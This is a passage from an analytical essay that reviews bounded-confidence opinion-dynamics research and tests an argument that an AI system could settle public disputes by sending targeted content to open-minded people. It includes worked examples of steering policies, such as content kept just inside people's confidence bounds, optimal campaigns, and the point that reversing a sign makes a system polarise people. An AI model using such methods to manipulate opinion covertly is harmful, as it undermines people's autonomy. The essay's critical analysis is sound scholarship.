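Pineda and Buendía (2015), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, confirmed the finding with their own simulations of 1,000 agents, again split into equal halves. Their version of the HK model updates one randomly chosen agent at a time, so the effect does not depend on everyone revising their opinion at once. However, the effect occurred over a smaller range of confidence bounds than in the DW model.

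The result depends on how closed-minded the closed-minded agents are. When Pineda and Buendía mixed agents with bounds of 0.22 and 0.10 in the DW model, the population converged in the centre. With bounds of 0.22 and 0.06, two large groups formed at about 0.25 and 0.75, then moved outwards because very closed-minded agents near the ends of the scale drew the open-minded ones towards them.

The outcome also depends on chance. Lorenz ran his 1,000 agents again with the same starting opinions and bounds, changing only who happened to meet whom, and this time they ended up in two camps.

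He also worked through every pair of bounds between about 0.05 and 0.35, with half the population in each group. Consensus was common even where both bounds were below the threshold for consensus under a shared bound, but the time it took varied widely. Near the pair 0.11 and 0.22, more than half of the population had gathered in the centre within 200 steps. Where one bound was very small and the other very large, the DW population had still not settled after 45,000 steps. The AI argument concerns, roughly, a few very open people among many very closed ones, so the slow cases are probably more relevant to it.

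### One open-minded person among five

Half of the population is not a small group. The five people who started at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 show what can go wrong when only one person is open-minded. With a shared bound of 0.25 under the HK rule, they ended in camps at 0.2 and 0.9. Now give C, the person at 0.4, a bound of 0.65 and leave the others at 0.25:

| Person | Start | After one update | After two updates | In the long run |
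|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.516 | 0.525 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

C hears everyone from the start and moves to the average of all five opinions, 0.48. That is 0.28 away from B, just outside B's bound. When C was closed-minded, it stayed near A and B and drew them up to 0.2. Now A and B no longer hear anyone closer to the centre, and they settle at 0.15. The camps end 0.75 apart instead of 0.7. C is alone between them, still listening to both camps although neither listens to C, a position Lorenz calls "sitting between the chairs".

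Adding more people like C would not help once the camps have settled. Suppose $m$ closed-minded people are in the smaller camp, $M$ are in the larger one, and the distance between the camps is $g$. Open-minded people who hear both camps gather at a point whose distances from the smaller and larger camps are

$$g\,\frac{M}{m+M} \quad\text{and}\quad g\,\frac{m}{m+M}.$$

The number of open-minded people does not appear in either expression. A camp starts to move only if its distance from the open-minded people's position is within its members' bound. Both distances are 0.375 and the bound is 0.25, so even a hundred open-minded people at 0.525 would not move A, B, D or E.

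C's position between the camps depends on the HK rule, which averages everyone within range at once. In the DW model, C would meet the others one at a time and swing back and forth. By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, C and each of the others would also have to end up either in agreement or at least 0.65 apart, so C could not stay in the middle permanently.

### How small the minority can be

Weisbuch and colleagues remarked that a few open-minded agents seem sufficient to produce consensus. They based this on a DW population of 8 open-minded agents with a bound of 0.4 and 192 closed-minded agents with a bound of 0.2. At first the closed-minded agents formed two camps, near 0.35 and 0.75, while the open-minded agents moved between them. After 12,000 meetings, or 60 for each agent, everyone was in one cluster.

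The 8 open-minded agents succeeded because one-to-one meetings moved them back and forth between the camps. Suppose an agent who listens to another moves halfway towards the other's opinion. When an open-minded agent at 0.5 meets someone at 0.75, only the open-minded agent moves, to 0.625, because the difference of 0.25 exceeds the other's bound. If it then meets another member of that camp, the difference is only 0.125, so both move to about 0.69. Two meetings with the lower camp then bring the open-minded agent back. In the first, it moves alone to 0.52, and in the second, it and a member of that camp both move to 0.43. Each round trip moves one closed-minded agent in each camp slightly towards the other camp, and that agent then pulls the rest of its camp a little in the same direction. Once the camps are within 0.2 of each other, they merge without further help.

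Weisbuch and colleagues report that the delay before the merger is proportional to the size of the population and to the ratio of closed-minded to open-minded agents. In their run the ratio was 24 to 1, and the delay was 2.5 meetings per head for each unit of the ratio. If that constant held at other ratios, an open-minded minority of 1 per cent would need about 250 meetings per head, and one of 0.1 per cent about 2,500. These figures rest on a single run, but they suggest that making the minority smaller mostly just delays the merger.

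But larger minorities have done worse. Buzás and Szilva (2025), in *The charm of independent voters*, gave 200 of 1,000 agents a bound of 0.30 and the other 800 a bound of 0.15. Perrier, Schawe and Hernández (2024), in *Phase coexistence in the fully heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause opinion dynamics model*, cite another case with a 20 per cent minority, from Lorenz's doctoral thesis.

| Simulation | Model | Open-minded share | Small and large bound | Outcome |
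|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisbuch and colleagues | DW | 4% | 0.2 and 0.4 | one cluster |
| Buzás and Szilva | DW | 20% | 0.15 and 0.30 | camps remain |
| Lorenz's thesis | HK | 20% | 0.1 and 0.3 | drift to one extreme |
| Lorenz, equal halves | DW | 50% | 0.11 and 0.22 | one main cluster, or two camps |
| Lorenz, equal halves | HK | 50% | 0.11 and 0.19 | one cluster |

When Buzás and Szilva started their agents from evenly spread opinions, the closed-minded majority formed three clusters, and the open-minded agents did not pull them together. When opinions started in two peaks, at 0.3 and 0.7, the population formed two main parties with smaller groups further out. In one run the open-minded agents stayed scattered in the centre, and in another most of them sided with the main parties. These patterns remained after 100 million meetings. By the proportional rule of Weisbuch and colleagues, about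 10,000 meetings should have been enough, so that rule cannot hold for every mixture of bounds, as they had suggested.

The size of the gap between camps relative to the open-minded agents' bound may explain part of the difference. In the run by Weisbuch and colleagues, the camps were 0.4 apart and the open-minded agents had a bound of 0.4, so one that had joined a camp was still just close enough to be influenced by the other. In the runs by Buzás and Szilva, the peaks were also 0.4 apart, but the open-minded agents had a bound of only 0.30, so one that had settled in one party was no longer influenced by the other.

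The scattered agents are harder to explain. If everyone can meet everyone, Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that agents with bounds of 0.30 cannot stay scattered within that distance of each other forever. Either these populations were still changing, extremely slowly, or the program differed from the standard rule. The distinction hardly matters for a public dispute, because a hundred million meetings among 1,000 agents is 200,000 per agent, which would take about 55 years at ten a day. Buzás and Szilva suggest that targeting open-minded voters could be enough to sway an outcome, but none of their simulations includes targeting.

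The share of closed-minded agents may matter more than the share of open-minded ones. In *Multi-Level Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, Kou, Zhao and colleagues (2012) divided 200 HK agents into closed-minded, moderate and open-minded groups. They began with shares of 1, 79 and 20 per cent, raised the closed-minded share in stages to 10 per cent, and kept it there while they tried open-minded shares of 20, 40 and 70 per cent. They concluded that the number of final opinions depends on the closed-minded share. The number of final opinions also grew with population size, at a rate equal to that share, so if 10 per cent of people are very closed-minded, adding 100 people adds about 10 final opinions.

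No minimum share of open-minded people therefore applies across these models. Four per cent was enough in one DW population, while 20 per cent was too few in another. The difference seems to depend on how far apart the camps were relative to the two bounds. An AI system could not determine whether there were enough open-minded people just by counting them correctly.

### When openness leaves the closed-minded behind

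Real populations probably contain many degrees of openness. Schawe and Hernández (2020), in *When open mindedness hinders consensus*, gave each HK agent its own bound, drawn uniformly from a range, and ran populations of up to 131,072 agents. They tried more than 8,000 ranges, nearly all with 1,000 runs each.

The lowest bound was fixed at 0.05 while the highest was raised step by step. The population was fragmented at first, but reached consensus once the highest bound passed about 0.22. At that point only about 12 per cent of the agents have a bound above 0.2, the threshold for consensus in the HK model when all agents share the same bound. This may be the most encouraging figure for the AI argument, although these populations also contain many moderately open people who can pass influence along.

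Consensus disappeared again as the highest bound rose further. Schawe and Hernández put the upper edge of the consensus range at 0.38 in a graph caption but at 0.32 in the text, in both the preprint and the published article. Their example runs at least show consensus at 0.3 and none at 0.4.

The loss occurs because open-minded agents move faster than closed-minded ones. In an evenly spread population, an agent at 0.2 with a bound of 0.4 hears every opinion from 0 to 0.6 and moves to 0.3 in one round. An agent at the same place with a bound of 0.05 hears equal numbers on either side and stays where it is. No agent can move further in one round than its own bound, so this one would need at least six rounds to reach the centre, even if there were always another agent just ahead of it. Very open agents gather in the centre long before that, which leaves the closed-minded ones without the neighbours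 who might have drawn them towards it.

Moderately open agents move more slowly and stay in contact with those behind them. Starnini and colleagues describe a similar benefit from small steps in the DW model. In the example run with a highest bound of 0.3, the groups left at the sides held only 3 per cent of the agents. Schawe and Hernández expect these groups to vanish in very large populations. With a highest bound of 0.4, each of the two side groups held about 5 per cent, and that share did not shrink as the population grew.

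The loss of consensus is smaller than the cluster sizes suggest. Schawe and Hernández count agents as one cluster only if their opinions agree to within 0.0001. In the run with a highest bound of 0.4, about 90 per cent of the agents ended with opinions close to 0.44, but at three slightly different values. About half of the population heard both side groups, 30 per cent heard only the lower one and 10 per cent heard neither, so their averages differed a little. The strict measure therefore puts the largest cluster at 50 per cent, whereas an opinion poll would show nine people in ten nearly agreeing and two small groups of holdouts.

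Schawe and Hernández found the same pattern with other distributions of openness, and when agents updated their opinions one at a time. If people behave at all like these agents, selecting the most open-minded people might be a poor strategy for an AI system. Moderately open people would have more influence on the closed-minded, because their opinions would stay close enough for the closed-minded to consider for longer.

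### Where the merged cluster ends up

A consensus can also form far from where most people started. In Lorenz's rerun of the 1,000 DW agents that ended in two camps, both camps drifted towards 0 because each kept being drawn down by contact with a very small group of closed-minded agents just below it. In another run, with different bounds, the population reached a consensus close to 1, although the random starting opinions did not lean towards 1. Pineda and Buendía also found that consensus often formed away from the centre.

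A small, stubborn group can move a large majority that never hears it. Suppose 90 people are at 0.6 and 5 holdouts are at 0.1, all with a bound of 0.1. Another 5 people are also at 0.6 but have a bound of 0.55. In the first round of the HK model, these 5 open-minded people hear the holdouts and move to 0.575. In the second round, the majority hears the open-minded people and moves down very slightly. The holdouts hear nobody outside their own group, so they stay where they are.

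Each later round closes one 380th of the gap between the majority and the holdouts. After 593 rounds the open-minded people are within 0.1 of the holdouts, who then begin to move, and two rounds later all 100 people agree at about 0.20. The open-minded people have brought about a consensus, but the five holdouts almost entirely determined where it settled, well below the starting average of 0.575.

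Lorenz ran the HK model with 50 agents, only 5 of them open-minded, and got both this kind of outcome and the deadlock of the five-person example. In one run, the whole population agreed on an extreme opinion at the opposite end of the scale from where the open-minded agents had started. He then kept the same starting opinions but made a different five agents open-minded. This time, two closed-minded camps formed and the open-minded agents stayed stuck between them.

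His systematic comparison of bounds could not have detected drift because it started from perfectly even opinions, so the pulls from the two sides cancelled exactly. In the HK calculations he restored this symmetry after every step because rounding errors would otherwise have upset it. Those calculations show how often mixed populations agree when nothing favours either side, but not how often a real population, which is never perfectly balanced, would agree on something moderate.

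Earlier studies that Lorenz reviews started with a few very closed-minded agents at both ends of the scale, with more open-minded agents between them. Depending on how open-minded they were, the agents in between gathered in the centre, split between the two ends or all moved to the same end.

The spread of opinion can shrink just as much when a population moves to one end of the scale as when it meets in the middle. A smaller spread therefore doesn't show that people would regard the question as settled, particularly those who ended up far from where they began.

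### Who knows whom

In most of these simulations, any agent can hear any other. On a social network, agents hear only their contacts, so a connection between two camps can depend on position as well as openness. *The bridges to consensus* (2021) studies HK agents on random networks and finds that they quickly polarise into two camps, which then merge very slowly. Short chains of agents with intermediate opinions, each linked to the next, draw the camps together. Very few chains are enough to do this, and they are so rare that a random sample of 100 agents contained no one from them. They cannot form when everyone hears everyone, because an agent who hears one member of a large camp then hears all of them and soon joins it.

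This finding changes what to expect on networks, where an older estimate put the HK threshold at 0.5. Perrier and colleagues cite later simulations, in which all agents share the same bound, and report that the threshold on random networks tends to zero as the population grows. The older estimate may have required every agent to agree, or its simulations may have been too small to contain such chains.

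Perrier and colleagues modelled networks of up to 92,681 agents with differing bounds, between 0.05 and 0.35, and about ten contacts each. The same kind of society could end up in three different states. In some runs, most agents ended near the centre, close together but not in full agreement, because closed-minded agents at both ends pulled on them. In others, most of the population moved to one extreme and a few agents stayed at the opposite end. The most surprising runs began the same way, but then the whole population slowly reversed and agreed on the opposite extreme.

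These reversals depended on a few agents with confidence bounds of around 0.3. They lagged slightly behind the majority, still had a closed-minded agent at the far end within their bounds, and were linked to that agent in the network. One run that did not reverse had a suitable open-minded agent and a suitable closed-minded one, but no link between them.

An AI system would therefore need much more information than who is open-minded. The links that cause a reversal form while opinions are moving, so they depend on each agent's opinion at the time as well as its bound and its contacts. Perrier and colleagues trained a simple neural network to predict the final outcome from the agents' properties, but the results were inconclusive. They note that 1,000 runs are few for training such a network.

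They also found that, on networks, populations of about 1,000 agents, a typical size in this literature, behaved very differently from much larger populations. Most of the mixed populations described above had 1,000 agents or fewer. Lorenz's idealised populations and the large runs of Schawe and Hernández avoid this weakness, but both assume that any agent can interact with any other.

On regular grids, where each agent can hear only nearby agents, a few of Perrier and colleagues' populations never settled. A small patch of agents kept cycling through the same opinions. Cycles like those of the six agents can therefore arise without anyone designing them, although Perrier and colleagues report that random connections remove them.

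The reversals took about a hundred times as long as the other outcomes. Perrier and colleagues point out that voters have limited time to form an opinion during an election campaign. In a vote held before the reversal, a large majority would choose one extreme, even though the population was on its way to unanimous support for the other.

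## How targeted content enters the model

None of the populations described so far contains an AI system. To add one, a modeller has to decide what its content is in mathematical terms. Under the HK rule, content can join a person's average as an extra voice:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{w\,u_i(t) + \sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t)}{w + |I_i(t)|}$$

Here $u_i(t)$ is the opinion expressed in the content that person $i$ sees in round $t$, and $w$ is the number of people whose combined weight the content has. To apply the confidence bound to content as well, a modeller sets $w$ to zero whenever that opinion is outside the person's range.

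The example of the five people who start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 shows how much these details matter. C, who starts at 0.4, has a bound of 0.65, and the others have bounds of 0.25. Without targeted content, the others end in camps at 0.15 and 0.9, and C ends alone between them. The table covers five ways of adding an AI system.

| Form of content | What changes | Where the five people end up |
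|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside signal | Everyone averages in the opinion 0.5, however distant it is | all at 0.5 |
| Stubborn agent | A sixth agent stays at 0.5, and only people within range respond to it | camps at 0.15 and 0.9, as before |
| Changed link | A starts to follow E | camps at 0.15 and 0.9, as before |
| Random exposure | B happens to see C's opinion one extra time in the first round | all at 0.69 |
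| Moving content | C sees content that shifts as the others move | agreement at a point that depends on the route |

The first two rows contain the same message. If it affects people however far their opinions are from it, everyone's opinion gets steadily closer to 0.5. If the confidence bound applies, only C, who was already in the middle, responds.

The new link has no effect because E's opinion is outside A's range. Under the DeGroot rule, by contrast, all five people agree at 0.48 when each averages with their neighbours in the line, and at 0.61 if A also listens to E, even though nobody has introduced a new opinion.

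The random exposure works by luck. Seeing C's opinion twice moves B, one of the closed-minded people, to 0.25 in the first round instead of leaving B at 0.2, which is just enough to keep C within range. B and C then draw A along, and all three meet D and E after eleven rounds. In the second round B and C come within 0.001 of losing contact, so a slightly different start would have produced two camps again.

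### Outlets that never change their message

Modellers often represent a broadcaster as a stubborn agent. *Mass Media Impact on Opinion Evolution in Biased Digital Environments* (Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues, 2023) added such outlets to a DW population of 100 agents with the same bound. After each meeting with another agent, an agent had a fixed chance of encountering an outlet. If the outlet's opinion was within the agent's bound, the agent moved halfway towards it. In some runs, a simulated recommendation system made encounters with similar opinions more likely.

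A single outlet at 0, the end of the scale, was most effective with open-minded populations. When everyone had a bound of 0.5, the entire population adopted the outlet's opinion, although without the outlet it would have agreed near the middle. When everyone had a bound of 0.2, only part of the population adopted the outlet's opinion, and the rest formed clusters elsewhere. Openness helps people reach agreement, but it also makes them easier for one-sided media to move, because they respond to outlets whose opinions are further from their own.

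The simulated recommendation system partly protected people from the outlet. It steered them towards others who thought alike, which preserved a cluster of opponents on the other side of the scale. In this model, personalisation, which critics blame for dividing the public, also stopped a single extreme source from winning everyone over.

Showing people the content more often did not necessarily win more of them over. Suppose an outlet is at 0, two people are at 0.25 and 0.5, and both have a bound of 0.4. If the first person encounters the outlet once and then talks to the second, they meet at 0.31, where the outlet can influence both. If the first person encounters the outlet twice before they talk, that person has moved to 0.06, too far from the second to influence them. Pansanella and colleagues found the same problem with a moderate outlet at 0.5. The more often people encountered it,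 the more clusters remained, including small groups left at the extremes.

They also tried a balanced set of three outlets, at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The most open-minded populations, with bounds of 0.4 or more, often failed even the first test of stability, that opinions stop moving, because many agents were within range of two outlets and kept moving between them.

### Changing who hears whom

A platform can also influence opinion without expressing one, by suggesting whom to follow. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring the Majority*, studied this with the rule of Friedkin and Johnsen, in which people stay partly attached to their starting opinions. Person $i$ starts at $s_i$ and updates according to

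$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\lambda_i)\,s_i + \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures susceptibility to influence and the weights $w_{ij}$ are equal for everyone the person follows. Following one more account therefore reduces the influence of all the others.

They aimed to push the median opinion past a threshold, so that the majority would change sides. On several real networks, they did this by increasing the number of links by at most 27 per cent. On a network of political blogs, an increase of about 11 per cent was enough, but none of the methods they tried that altered individual agents reached the target. These interventions are large, since someone who follows 100 accounts would gain 11 to 27 new ones, and the model assumes that people accept every suggestion.

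The majority can also change without the question being settled. The median can cross the threshold when a few people near it move slightly, while the camps remain as far apart as before. This rule has no confidence bound, so a new contact from the opposite camp influences people as readily as one from their own. Under the HK or DW rule, suggesting such a contact would have no effect unless the two people's opinions were already within the bound.

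The same difference explains why random exposure looks so powerful in some models. In *Depolarization of opinions on social networks through random nudges* (Pal, Kumar and Santhanam, 2022), an opinion can be any number, positive for one side of an issue and negative for the other, and its size represents conviction. Agents mostly choose contacts with similar opinions. Each contact pushes an agent towards the contact's own side, and without contacts the agent's opinion fades to zero.

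Pal and colleagues then made a small share of contacts random. In a population of 10,000 agents that had split into two camps, making 1 per cent of contacts random was enough to produce a single peak of opinion around zero. When the share was higher, most runs ended with everyone on the same side. Random contacts expose both camps to the same overall mix of opinion, so a slight majority that arises by chance can grow until it includes everyone. One-sided outcomes became common at a share close to the one that produced the central peak.

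Their remedy was to give random contacts to only a fraction $f$ of the agents. If $p$ is the share of those agents' contacts that is random, the best combinations lay along a curve of the form

$$p \cdot f^A = B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants fitted to the simulations. A smaller group therefore needs more random contacts. This is the closest their model comes to the idea of a receptive group, but the agents in the fraction are no more open than anyone else.

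In the model of Pal and colleagues, people with distant opinions are less likely to meet, but their meetings can still have an effect. Under the HK rule, random contact with people whose opinions fall outside a person's range would change nothing. Whether random exposure would help a divided public therefore depends on whether people rarely hear the other side or hear it and disregard it.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a tutorial by De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), gives another reason for caution. In its model, opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and each user moves part of the way towards whatever the system recommends. A system that maximises engagement shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Two groups that start just either side of 0.5 then drift to opposite ends. When De Pasquale and colleagues replaced a fifth of the recommendations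 with random content, opinions fluctuated and the gap between the groups shrank.

It may not become very small, though. The average recommendation for a user who stays above 0.5 is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, so that user's opinion fluctuates around 0.9. For a user who stays below 0.5, the figure is 0.1. The random content makes these opinions less extreme, but the system still drives people apart.

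### A campaign with one opinion per round

A steering policy is a rule that sets which opinion the content expresses at each moment and who sees it. Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Opinion Control*, asked how hard it is to find a good one. In their "campaign problem", eleven voters start with opinions at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each with a bound of 0.15. In every round a campaigner states one opinion anywhere on the scale, and every voter within 0.15 of it includes it in their average. The campaigner wants as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 when the campaign ends.

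If the voters follow the DeGroot rule with equal weights, the problem is trivial, because all eleven land in the target interval after one round. Hegselmann and colleagues expected to solve the HK version quickly and move on to larger cases, but they could not solve all of it even with specialised optimisation software.

Three voters are in the interval at the start. The most a campaign can have there is four after two rounds, five after three, and six after four, five or six rounds. For campaigns of seven to nine rounds, Hegselmann and colleagues found ways to convince eight voters but could not rule out better ones. With ten rounds, they convinced all eleven.

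The successful campaigns had no obvious pattern, except that the content usually stood exactly at the edge of some voter's range, where it shifts that voter's opinion most. A good ten-round campaign was not an extension of a good nine-round one. In one case with randomly chosen starting opinions, the campaigner could convince five voters in two rounds but only three voters in three rounds, because voters keep influencing each other during the extra round and the campaigner cannot keep them all convinced.

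The best campaigns were also very sensitive to small errors. An early version of the program found a campaign that seemed to convince ten of the eleven voters. When Hegselmann and colleagues recalculated it with exact fractions, it convinced only four. Ordinary rounding errors had changed who was within range of whom. An AI system would have to estimate opinions from people's behaviour, and its errors would be many orders of magnitude larger.

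But a campaigner with plenty of time does not need such precision. Hegselmann and colleagues proved that if all the starting opinions and the target are at least one bound away from the ends of the scale, $n$ voters with a shared bound $\varepsilon$ can all be in the target interval within about

$$\frac{2n+1}{\varepsilon} + 2$$

rounds. For eleven voters with a bound of 0.15, that is about 155. The campaigner repeatedly places the content one bound above the lowest voter, which pulls the rear of the group forward until everyone is within range of everyone else. They then agree, and the content leads them together to the target.

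The proof works for any target in the permitted part of the scale, so if people resembled these voters, one patient and well-informed source could bring a divided public to agree on almost any position. This makes the hope of settling a dispute more credible, but it gives no reason to expect a compromise.

### Content that stays just inside the bound

Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, applied the same idea to large networks. In their version of bounded confidence, opinions change continuously rather than in rounds:

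$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \sum_j \lambda_{ji}\, f(\theta_j - \theta_i), \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases} \omega x & \text{if } |x| \le \varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the opinion of person $i$, $\lambda_{ji}$ is how often $i$ receives posts from $j$, and $\omega$ is the persuasive strength of a post. A post's effect on a reader grows with its distance from the reader's opinion until that distance reaches $\varepsilon$, and then drops to zero.

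Given this function, the best content for a single reader expresses an opinion of $\theta_i + \varepsilon$ to raise the reader's opinion, or $\theta_i - \varepsilon$ to lower it. The content has to change as the reader's opinion changes. With a bound of 0.1, a fixed message at 1 has no effect on anyone below 0.9. If people instead averaged everything they read, a fixed message at the target would be best.

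Even ideal content moves opinions slowly. In Chen and Zaman's simulations, the source posts ten times a day, $\omega$ is 0.003 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so a reader whom nobody else influences moves by at most $10 \times 0.003 \times 0.1 = 0.003$ a day. Crossing half the scale would take more than five months. In the network simulations, Chen and Zaman also let the content itself change by at most 0.001 a day, or 0.365 a year.

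The best way to raise the average opinion is sometimes to lower one person's opinion first. In a small example, one person is at 1 and has a follower at 0, who is too far away to be influenced by them. Content that reaches the follower can lead them upward step by step. If the content reaches only the person at 1, the best policy brings that person all the way down to the follower and then leads both back up. For large networks, Chen and Zaman had to use a simpler policy, which picks whatever content helps most at the moment. That policy never lowers an opinion first, so in the second case it would leave the follower at 0.

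They tested this simpler policy on two Twitter networks, one from the 2016 US presidential election and one from the 2019 Gilets Jaunes protests in France. They took 30,000 users from each and simulated a year in which content directly reached at most 100 of them, or 0.3 per cent. The networks were real, but the bounded-confidence rule generated the opinion changes.

The policy could pursue different goals. To reduce the variance of opinion, it weights each reader's movement by how far the reader is from the average opinion $\mu$:

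$$-(\theta_i - \mu).$$

The policy then favors moving readers above the average down and readers below it up. To increase the variance, the policy uses $+(\theta_i - \mu)$ instead. The rest of the calculation is the same, so a system that can reduce disagreement can also increase it with only a change of sign.

In Chen and Zaman's charts, the largest reduction in variance is about 12 per cent and the largest increase about 80 per cent. At least by this measure, polarising these populations was much easier than bringing their opinions closer together. A single source with a fixed message usually made no difference.

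The variance of opinions could fall while separate camps remained. Opinions in the US network formed three clusters, on the left, in the centre and on the right. One source meant to reduce the variance did reduce it, and the left and centre clusters merged into a sharp peak at 0.45, but the right-hand cluster remained.

Adding sources usually helped, because each could lead a group of readers with similar opinions. But ten sources with ten readers each reduced variance more than a hundred sources with one reader each. In the French network, the single-source policy could reach up to 100 readers without penalty but used only 7 to 16, because the rest would not have improved the result.

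These simulations test premises 3 and 4, that content changes the opinions of the people who see it and that those people change everyone else's. They provide little evidence about premise 2, because everyone has the same bound, so there is no open-minded minority. The policy chose its readers from the 1,000 users with the most followers, according to how much each one improved the simulated outcome. An operator with such a policy might not need to know who was open-minded, but would need to know everyone's current opinion.

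### When stronger content leaves people further away

A hard cut-off at the confidence bound is a crude description of how people react to disagreement. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, replaced it with a gradual decline. Their opinions run from −1 to 1, and everyone updates according to

$$x_i(t+1) = a\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-a)\,u_i\,e^{-\alpha(u_i - x_i(t))^2}.$$

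The first part is ordinary DeGroot averaging with other people. The second is the person's response to a recommendation expressing opinion $u_i$. The parameter $\alpha$, called sensitivity, sets how quickly a recommendation loses its effect as it gets further from the person's opinion, so a high sensitivity corresponds to a small confidence bound.

Suppose an operator wants everyone to end up at 1 and sends the same recommendation $u$ to all of them. If everyone already agrees on some opinion $\xi$, they stay there when

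$$\xi = u\,e^{-\alpha(u - \xi)^2}.$$

One solution is always $\xi = u$, where everyone has accepted the recommendation. At a sensitivity of 4, this is the only solution when $u$ is below 0.7835. Above that value, two more appear, and the one further from the target is stable against small disturbances.

The second resting point is at about 0.05 when the recommendation is 0.9. If everyone starts below roughly 0.55, they end up at that lower point, and if everyone starts above 0.55, they end up at 0.9. A milder recommendation of 0.5 brings everyone to 0.5 from any starting point. The stronger message can therefore leave a moderate population much further from the target than the weaker one would. Grünter and colleagues saw this in a simulated network of 20 agents, where some populations moved away from the recommendation.

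This apparent warning against pushing too hard depends on an unusual feature of the equation. When a recommendation is too far from a person's opinion to influence it, the exponential is close to zero, and so is the whole second term. The person's new opinion is then an average of other people's opinions and 0. A rejected recommendation therefore pulls them towards the middle of the scale instead of having no effect. Someone at 0.4 who rejects content at 0.9 becomes more neutral, though nothing in the model accounts for this.

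To see how much rests on this, one can change the response so that a rejected recommendation leaves the person where they were:

$$x_i(t) + (u_i - x_i(t))\,e^{-\alpha(u_i - x_i(t))^2}.$$

The recommendation is now the only resting point, and the threshold disappears. If everyone starts at 0, with $a$ at 0.5 and a sensitivity of 4, content at 0.9 brings them to about 0.81 after 15 rounds. In the original equation, they would have ended near 0.05. Very distant content no longer drives anyone away from the target, but it is still nearly useless. A group that starts at −1 would need nearly 20,000 rounds to move 0.01 towards content at 0.9.

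Grünter and colleagues also designed a recommendation for each person separately:

$$u_i = \frac{x_i + \sqrt{x_i^2 + 2/\alpha}}{2},$$

or 1 wherever this formula gives a higher number.

They proved that under this policy everyone converges on the target of 1 from any starting point, and that no other policy gets people there faster. Part of this success comes from the pull towards zero. At a sensitivity of 4, a person at −1 receives content at 0.11, which is much too distant to persuade them. They move towards the middle mainly because the equation pulls them towards zero when they reject the content.

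This time the main result still holds after the correction. If rejected content has no effect on people's opinions, content moves each person most when it stays $1/\sqrt{2\alpha}$ ahead of their opinion, or about 0.35 at a sensitivity of $\alpha = 4$. With $a$ at 0.5, a group in agreement then moves by about 0.11 per round until it nears the target, so it needs roughly 20 rounds to cross the whole scale. This is the gradual version of Chen and Zaman's rule, and it works for the same reason.

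An operator would have to estimate people's sensitivity, and overestimating their openness is worse for the operator than underestimating it. Grünter and colleagues simulated an operator who knew only that sensitivity was between 3 and 10, when the true value was 7. Assuming the least open value, 10, slowed convergence but did not prevent it. Assuming the most open value, 3, made the recommendations too ambitious, and the population never reached the target. A system that mistakes politeness for openness would also be overestimating openness.

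### Leading the five people to agreement

Moving content can also bring the five people together. Left alone, C jumps to 0.48 in the first round and loses contact with B. Suppose the AI system instead holds C back at 0.34, 0.24 above A, and then keeps C 0.24 above the pair on the left. A and B then always hear C and keep following.

| Round | Content shown to C | A | B | C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
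| 1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 8 | none | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Six updates after C reaches 0.34, the two camps are within range of each other. If the content then stops, all five people agree at 0.74 in the next round. The model therefore produces the agreement predicted by the argument about AI, although only C, the one open-minded person among the five, has seen any of the content.

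It did so only because the content had a lot of influence over C. C still hears the other four people, and their opinions pull C back towards the middle. In the table, the content counts for as much as six people in C's average. If it counted for five, the last step would require an opinion slightly above 1, which is off the scale.

The agreement is also far from the starting average of 0.48. A has moved from 0 to 0.74, while D has moved only from 0.8. The content led the left pair across the gap and left the right pair almost where it was. Other routes take the same people to different agreements in the same number of rounds:

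| Route of the content | Where all five agree |
|---|---|
| C stays 0.24 above the left pair | 0.74 |
| C stays 0.24 below the right pair | 0.30 |
| C leads the left pair for two rounds, then the right pair | 0.45 |

The opinions, the confidence bounds and the weight of the content are the same in all three cases. In each case, the spread of opinion falls to zero, which ends the dispute, and the content can be withdrawn. Only the route differs, and it determines whether the public settles on 0.30 or 0.74.

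An operator doesn't avoid this choice by intervening as little as possible, either. On the first route, two rounds of content are enough, because C can then bring the camps together without further help. The camps agree at 0.69, still well to the right of the five people's starting average. To bring them close to that average, the operator would have to decide that it was the right place to end and then plan a route there.

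## What happens to the predictions if the AI changes openness

In the steering example, the five people's confidence bounds stayed at 0.65 for C and 0.25 for everyone else. This is because, under Premise 6, content may change what people think but not how far an opinion can be from their own before they ignore it.

If that premise is false, one number per person cannot adequately describe openness. Someone who spends weeks reading what an AI system selects might become more open to the system without becoming more open to a neighbour. People who never see the content could change too, for instance by trusting C less once they learn where C's new opinions come from. Let $c_{ij}$ be the largest difference of opinion at which person $i$ still takes person $j$ into account, with a separate bound for the content. A bound that grows or shrinks with experience is called an adaptive confidence bound.

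Most of what follows starts from the state the five people reach without any content, where A and B are at 0.15, C is at 0.525, and D and E are at 0.9.

### When the content changes the receptive group

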